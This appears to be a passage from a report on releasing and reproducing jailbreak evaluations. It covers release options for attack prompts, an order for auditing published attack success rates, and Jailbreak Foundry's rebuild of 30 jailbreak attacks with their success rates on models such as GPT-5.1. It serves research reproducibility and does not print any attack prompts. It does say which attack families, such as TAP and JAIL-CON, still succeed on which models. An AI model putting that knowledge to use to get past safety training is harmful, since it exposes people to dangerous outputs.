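A team can choose an option between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing. The table shows who could still carry out the three levels of verification under each option.

| Option | Rescore the responses | Resend the prompts | Regenerate the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, including code | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Gated dataset | Approved users | Approved users | Approved users, if it includes the code |
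| Regenerated prompts | Anyone, for published editions | Anyone, for published editions | Anyone with the code, but the rates may change |
| Private test set | Authorized reviewers | Authorized reviewers | Authorized reviewers |
| Delayed release | Anyone, after the delay | Anyone, if the model is still available | Anyone, if the release includes the code |
| Responses and labels only | Anyone | No outsider | No outsider, unless the code is public |

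**Gated datasets** require users to get approval before downloading the data. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 harmful requests, plus 8,800 prompts made by rewriting each request in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion and ciphers. Maple and colleagues report that the dataset is gated.

Gating helps keep prompts out of the web data that companies collect for training. Gating is more useful for SORRY-Bench than for a collection of old prompts, because only 26 of its 440 requests exactly match requests in the earlier datasets it drew on. But once someone has a copy, the maintainers can't easily stop them from sharing it or training on it.

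Maintainers can replace prompts before they become too familiar. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a system called JBDistill. It applies several known attacks to HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, using four small open-weight models to develop and test the prompts. One version keeps the 500 prompts that work on the most models.

Zhang and colleagues built a new set without any of the old prompts, and it ranked ten other models in nearly the same order as the original set. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.822, meaning the two sets agreed on the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models. The original set could clearly separate only 32 of the pairs, so some of the four disagreements may have been between models that were almost tied.

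JBDistill is a promising way to keep comparing models after old prompts leak. It is less suitable for checking an attack's published success rate, because it discards prompts that fail. It also reuses the same behaviors, so developers could still train on those. Zhang and colleagues argue that releasing the code adds little risk because the attacks it uses are already public. JailbreakBench makes the same argument, but in both cases the release still saves an attacker time. JBDistill does so by finding the prompts that work on the most models.

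**Private test sets** give the best protection against developers training on the test prompts, as long as the prompts stay private. Testing a hosted model means sending the prompts to its vendor, who may keep them. This is partly why Maple and colleagues used only open-weight models, though they still ran them through an outside host. Using both public and private prompts, as AILuminate does, also helps detect training on the test. If a model does much better on the public set than on a similar private one, its developer may have trained on the public prompts.

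Delaying the release of attack prompts gives vendors time to respond and still lets outsiders check the result later. Maple and colleagues gave developers 14 days' notice before publishing their results, which is probably not enough time to retrain a model. But a long delay can make a result on a hosted model impossible to check. OpenAI plans to retire the first version of GPT-5 after 16 months, so a 12-month delay would leave at most four months to resend the prompts.

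Delaying publication also works well with replacing prompts regularly. MLCommons (2026) describes a system for AILuminate in which maintainers retire prompts and commission new ones to fill gaps in coverage. Maintainers of such a benchmark could publish prompts after retiring them, when developers can no longer use them to improve their scores.

A team that delays release should immediately publish a hash of the complete file, so that anyone can confirm the prompts haven't changed when they come out. One hash for the whole file is safer than a hash for each prompt, since someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against its hash.

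If a paper publishes only the responses and labels, readers can still rescore the results, compare judges and look for obvious mistakes without seeing the attack prompts, because JailbreakBench's judge needs only the behavior and the response. Stanford's AIMS catalogue already supports this by providing the stored responses from Chao and colleagues alongside decisions from the current judge and earlier ones.

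The responses can be more dangerous than the prompts. If an attack gets working instructions for a weapon, it makes little sense to hide the prompt but publish the instructions. In such cases, the team can publish only the judge's labels. Readers can then recalculate the success rate and compare attacks on each behavior, but they can't check the labels against the responses.

### Choosing what to release

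A researcher who publishes a new attack should usually release the prompts so that others can check it. An organization that rates models for buyers has more reason to keep its prompts private, because developers gain directly from higher scores.

Prompts from the same attack paper may need different treatment. It seems reasonable to publish prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2 immediately, since both models are old and easy to attack in other ways. If a template works on a current hosted model, the team should warn the vendor, agree on a release date and publish the labels and a hash in the meantime. For behaviors that could lead to mass casualties, the team should withhold both the prompts and the responses, and ask an independent reviewer to resend the prompts and report the result.

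## Rerunning published attacks and comparing the rates

Rerunning an attack can answer three different questions about its published success rate:

1. Does the same code give the same number under the same settings?
2. Does an independent implementation give that number?
3. Does the attack also work on other models, under another judge?

If rerunning the original code reproduces the published success rate, the researchers probably reported it accurately. The rate could still come from a bug in the code, which a rerun would repeat. An independent implementation is unlikely to contain the same bug, so a matching rate is stronger evidence that the result is correct. A match also suggests that the paper describes the attack well enough for others to test it. Testing with other models and judges shows how far the result extends, and an attack can fail in those tests even if its published rate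 was correct.

Researchers may call any of these a reproduction, so two studies can seem to disagree when they tested different things. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks and tried to match each paper's model and judge. Their rates differed from the published ones by an average of +0.26 percentage points. Maple and colleagues, who tested old attacks on newer models with their own judge, report that they couldn't reproduce some published rates for the MLCommons benchmark.

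### The order of an audit

An auditor should start with the check that takes the least work and change one thing at a time. Each step below keeps what earlier steps have confirmed, so a mismatch has only a few likely causes.

| Step | What the auditor does | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recounts the stored labels | An arithmetic mistake, a different counting rule or missing entries |
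| 2 | Scores the stored responses again with the original judge | A different judge version, prompt, threshold or temperature |
| 3 | Sends the stored prompts to the original target again | A changed model, chat template, response length or filter |
| 4 | Runs the original attack code several times | An unreported setting, a changed helper model or a team that submitted its best run |
| 5 | Writes a new implementation and tests it on the same target with the same judge | A detail missing from the paper, or a mistake in either program |
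| 6 | Changes the judge, then the target model | A result that holds only for the original judge or model |

Suppose a paper reports 60 successes on 100 behaviors. The auditor recounts the labels and gets 60, rescores the responses and gets 60, and resends the prompts and gets 59. Three fresh runs of the attack code then give 44, 46 and 49. The judge and the target model evidently don't explain the drop, so the team probably submitted its best run or left out a setting. If the auditor had started by writing a new implementation and got 46, they couldn't have told whether the drop came from one of these causes or from a mistake in the new program.

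If a vendor has retired the target model, the audit of the published rate has to stop after step 2. The auditor can still run the attack on another model, but that only shows whether the attack works on that model.

### Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks

Independent implementations used to be too much work for most audits. Jailbreak Foundry, a system built by Fang and colleagues, takes 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into a working program, not counting the final test. One AI agent writes a plan from the paper, a second writes the program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line. The agents also used the official code for the 22 of 30 attacks where it was available, and rebuilt the other eight from the paper alone.

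Fang and colleagues then tested each program with the same behaviors, target model and attack settings as its paper, and the same judge where possible. For each attack, they subtracted the published rate from the new one. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a mean of +0.26 and a mean absolute value of 5.7.

The mean is close to zero because rates that were too high canceled out rates that were too low. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference for attack $i$. Fourteen attacks exceeded their published rates by a total of 92.5 points, 14 fell short by a total of 84.8, and two matched exactly:

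$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_i \Delta_i = \frac{92.5 - 84.8}{30} \approx 0.26, \qquad \frac{1}{30}\sum_i |\Delta_i| = \frac{92.5 + 84.8}{30} \approx 5.9$$

The mean difference shows that the rebuilt attacks weren't systematically stronger or weaker than the originals. The mean absolute difference is more useful to someone checking one paper because it measures how far off a typical result was.

The second figure comes to 5.9 instead of the published 5.7 because the paper lists three differences incorrectly. In the version of July 20, 2026, the rates for QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill give differences of +1.8, −4.2 and −9.5, but the table lists +1.2, −2.2 and −6.3. The 5.7 matches the incorrect differences, although the published mean of +0.26 matches the rates. The errors barely affect the overall result, but anyone citing one of these three attacks should use the rates.

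Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed by more than 10:

| Attack | How it disguises the request | Official code | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Hidden wording | Yes | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | Hidden wording | Yes | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | A mix of disguises | Yes | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
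| ReNeLLM | An invented scenario | Yes | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | An invented scenario | No | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | Rewording | Yes | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The 30 published rates average 84%. If an attack had that chance of success on each of 50 requests, two runs of the same program would differ by about 6 points on average. The difference would be smaller if the attack either always worked or always failed on most requests.

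When rerun on GPT-4, PAIR succeeded 64% of the time, close to the 62% reported in its paper. JailbreakBench reports 34% for PAIR on GPT-4, but it uses different behaviors and a different judge, so its result doesn't contradict the 64%.

### Why the agreement looks better than it is

An attack got an extra round of repair only if its rate was more than 10 percentage points below the published rate. For the six attacks that qualified, a longer-running agent looked for the cause and changed the program. The system kept the new version unless its rate was lower than the old version's. Four attacks had rates more than 10 points above the published ones, but they got no extra repair.

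This one-sided rule raised the overall mean difference and is partly why it is near zero. Before the repairs, the six attacks fell short by 16.2 points on average. If Fang and colleagues had not repaired them, the overall mean would have been between −1 and −2 points and the mean absolute difference about 7.5, which is still fairly good agreement.

Looking for bugs after a poor result is reasonable, but an auditor who does so only when the reproduced rate is below the published one will tend to confirm published rates, including exaggerated ones. It would be fairer to look for and fix bugs whenever the two rates differ by at least 10 points in either direction, and to report the results before and after the fixes.

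Half of the 30 published rates were at least 90%, so the rebuilt versions of those attacks could exceed them by at most 10 points. GTA, a multi-turn attack, matched its published rate of 100%, but this is weak evidence that the rebuilt program works in the same way as the original, because two quite different programs could both reach 100% on an easy target.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran some further checks. They compared four rebuilt attacks with the official code on eight criteria, such as the prompts, the search and the stopping rule. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16 out of 16. For an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense, they ran both versions on three requests and got the same successes and failures. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, they describe these as targeted checks, not as proof for all 30 attacks.

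The rebuilt ReNeLLM program passed this code comparison with 13 points, even though its attack success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher than the published rate. It used a fixed temperature where the original varied it, which may explain part of the gap.

In a separate test, Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReNeLLM without the planning agent and got a rate of 58.0%, almost exactly the published 58.9%. The full system had produced 72.4%. The simpler system probably matched the paper by luck.

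The rate also depends on which AI model writes the plan. For GTA, it fell from 100% to 46% when a different model wrote the plan. An auditor who had used only that model might have accused the GTA paper of serious exaggeration. When a rebuilt attack falls far short of the published rate, it makes sense to try another agent or ask the original team before blaming the paper.

The study has other limits:

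- Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge when the original judge was unavailable or impractical. For three attacks, it replaced human readers.
- They tested one setting per paper, usually the most recent GPT model in the main results. A match there doesn't confirm the paper's rates on other models.
- They included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench.
- They left out white-box attacks such as GCG, whose published rates on Llama-2 vary so widely.

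### What released code adds

To measure the value of official code, Fang and colleagues had agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. The agents read the code but didn't run it. Access to the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The mean in the original papers was 77.0%.

The individual results vary much more than these averages suggest. The rates without code in this table come from subtracting each reported gain from the rate in the main results:

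| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt without code | Rebuilt with code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 |

The five gains average 20.8 points, but the published means imply an average gain of 19.8, so at least one of the figures must be slightly wrong.

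Having the official code helped most with attacks that need a lot of code around the main method. GTA's official code is 2,559 lines long, which is too much for a paper to describe fully in prose. According to Fang and colleagues, papers often leave out default settings, exact prompt formatting, retry rules and supporting code. If a helper model refuses or returns text in the wrong format, and the official code tries again while the rebuilt version counts a failure, the two can get very different rates from the same idea. The code helped little with EquaCode because that attack mostly fills in a template, which the paper can print.

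However, a higher rate isn't necessarily closer to the published one. With code, GTA went from 48.6 points below its published rate to an exact match. The other four attacks moved further from their published rates, and their average distance rose from about 6 points to about 13.

A rerun that scores above the published rate has also failed to reproduce it. Fang and colleagues attribute the rebuilt SATA-MLM's higher rate partly to more reliable retries, which make it a stronger attack than the original. A new attack with an 80% success rate would beat SATA-MLM's published 68% but lose to the rebuilt version's 88%. A rerun's rate can also be too high because of a more lenient judge, extra attempts or a change in the target model.

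A rebuilt rate of 88% makes it less likely that the original team exaggerated, but it doesn't confirm that the original 68% is correct.

The average gain of about 20 points shouldn't be applied to other attacks, because Fang and colleagues chose the five partly for their large positive differences in the main results. Across all 30 attacks, those with official code averaged 2.0 points above their published rates, and those without it averaged 4.5 points below. The average absolute difference was slightly larger for the attacks with code, at 6.2 points compared with 5.2. This isn't a controlled comparison, because teams that release code may work on more complicated attacks.

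The experiment also understates how useful code is to an auditor, because the agents only read the code, as a more detailed description of the attack. An auditor who runs the official code can check the published number directly, without wondering whether a new implementation contains a mistake.

### Toolkits that found errors in shared code

Jailbreak Foundry omits GCG, a gap that *AdversariaLLM* (2025) partly fills. *AdversariaLLM* introduced a toolkit with 12 attacks and corrected several errors in earlier implementations. With the same model weights, behaviors and attack algorithm, the corrections raised the success rate by up to 28% on some models. The paper illustrates the effect with GCG on Llama-2-7B, using HarmBench's behaviors excluding the copyright ones.

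One error in HarmBench and other earlier toolkits meant that a GCG prompt could work during the search but fail when sent as ordinary text. GCG searches over sequences of tokens, but a chatbot user can only send text, which the system then splits into tokens. Some sequences that GCG finds can't come from any text, because characters on either side of a token boundary merge into one token. The toolkits checked only the added string for these merges, so they missed the ones that occurred where it met the surrounding text.

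*AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation instead. In 3,000 runs of GCG, its filter rejected 56.4% of candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for an earlier tool. This difference of 1.7 percentage points affected 94% of the runs. The 28% increase also reflects other fixes, such as those to the markers that end a turn, so it isn't clear how much came from the filter.

Processing prompts of different lengths together, which saves time, can also change the model's responses. Under greedy decoding, each response should match the one the model gives when it receives that prompt alone. With a widely used Hugging Face function, only 19% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B matched over 256 tokens. With the toolkit's own function, 71% matched.

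The effect was largest for R2D2, the defended model that HarmBench released. Its responses matched for less than one token on average with the standard function, and for about 110 tokens with the new one. Small rounding differences would not normally cause a gap nearly that large. R2D2's published success rate may still be right, because two differently worded refusals get the same label, but when rerunning a test on R2D2 it is worth processing a sample of prompts one at a time and comparing the labels. The new function did slightly worse than the standard one on Phi-3, one of the six models tested.

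Some chat templates also insert the current date, so if an auditor reruns a test a month later with identical code, the model receives a different input. *AdversariaLLM* therefore stores the complete sequence of tokens that the model received, including the system prompt and the template. This is more reliable than storing the prompt and the name of the template, and it takes little space.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation setups add noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly. This paper and *AdversariaLLM* share an author, Tim Beyer, so they aren't fully independent evidence. But the errors that *AdversariaLLM* describes are specific enough for others to check in the public code.

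A shared toolkit makes comparisons fairer because every attack runs with the same templates and settings. It can also spread a mistake to every study that uses it, so matching results from two teams that use it are weaker confirmation than matching results from separate implementations. Many researchers still write their own code, and *AdversariaLLM* notes that few have adopted the earlier toolkits. It aims to make its separate package of 13 judges easier to add to existing projects. The package warns users when their settings for a judge differ from those in the paper that introduced it.

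### The same 30 attacks on ten models

An attack that reproduces well on its original target may still fail on another model. Fang and colleagues tested this by running all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge in every run.

On GPT-5.1, the newest of the ten models, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average. Six never succeeded, and the most effective succeeded 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was more robust, with an average of 9.1%. Fifteen attacks never succeeded on it, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was at the other extreme, with an average of 78.8% and no attack below 50%.

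The original papers reported an average success rate of 84% for the same attacks, mostly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The rates on GPT-5.1 were more than 50 points lower on average.

A high published rate on one model did not predict success on another. On GPT-4o, the published rates were 94% for TAP, which revises its prompts using the target's responses, and 92% for JAIL-CON-CIT, which obscures the request. On GPT-5.1, TAP succeeded on none of the requests, while JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 94%. However, JAIL-CON-CIT failed on every request to GPT-OSS-120B.

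The best general approach also depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for those that try many independent variations. On GPT-5.1, the second group did better, at 50.9% compared with 26.8%. Only five of the 30 attacks belong to that group, and two of those are versions of JAIL-CON, so a few attacks strongly influence this comparison.

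Twenty of the 30 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests for six or more of the ten models, so it is reasonable to expect a strong attack on GPT-4o to work on some other models of its generation. But the published rate is a poor estimate of how well it will work on any particular one of them.

These runs make the attacks easier to compare than their papers do, but each attack kept its designers' settings, and PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than most of the others. The shared judge may also suit some attacks better than others. The ranking therefore applies to those settings, and a different budget could change it.

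Nguyen and colleagues found large differences between models too. Under their rubric judge, the persuasion attack succeeded on all 50 requests for Vicuna-7B, but on only 22% for Llama 2-7B and 36% for Qwen3-8B. They say their results aren't meant to reproduce the original scores. They ran PAIR with three parallel searches, where JailbreakBench's example uses 30, and gave GCG 250 rounds instead of the 500 in the PAIR paper's comparison. Because of these smaller settings, a lower rate than a published one for either attack isn't a failed replication.

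### Why MLCommons could not reproduce some rates

Maple and colleagues give four reasons why some attacks didn't reach their published rates:

- Papers define success differently, from any response without a refusal to one that achieves the harmful goal.
- Even papers with similar definitions use different methods to decide whether a response meets them.
- Some of the attacks are several years old, and newer models may resist them better.
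- An attack tuned to one model or model family may not transfer to others.

All four reasons concern a change of judge or target model, and none implies that a published rate was wrong for the system the original team tested. Jailbreak Foundry's results fit this explanation, because its rates were usually close to the published ones under matched settings but often very different on other models.

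Weak settings are a less likely cause, because Maple and colleagues used the most successful of several settings for each attack. But the settings that worked best on their three trial models may not have been best for the original targets. With only about 15 trial requests, a measured rate is also imprecise. If an attack succeeds on eight of 15, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 75%.

MLCommons doesn't name the attacks that fell short or say by how much, so it is hard to draw further conclusions. Its implementations could also contain mistakes that the member organization's review missed, because reading code doesn't always reveal why a rate is wrong, as ReNeLLM shows.

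MLCommons could test its explanation by running its implementations on the original target models, where these are still available, and using the original judges. It would not have to reveal any attack. If the average gap nearly disappeared, the new models and judge would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, the problem would lie in MLCommons' code, in details missing from the papers or in the published rates.
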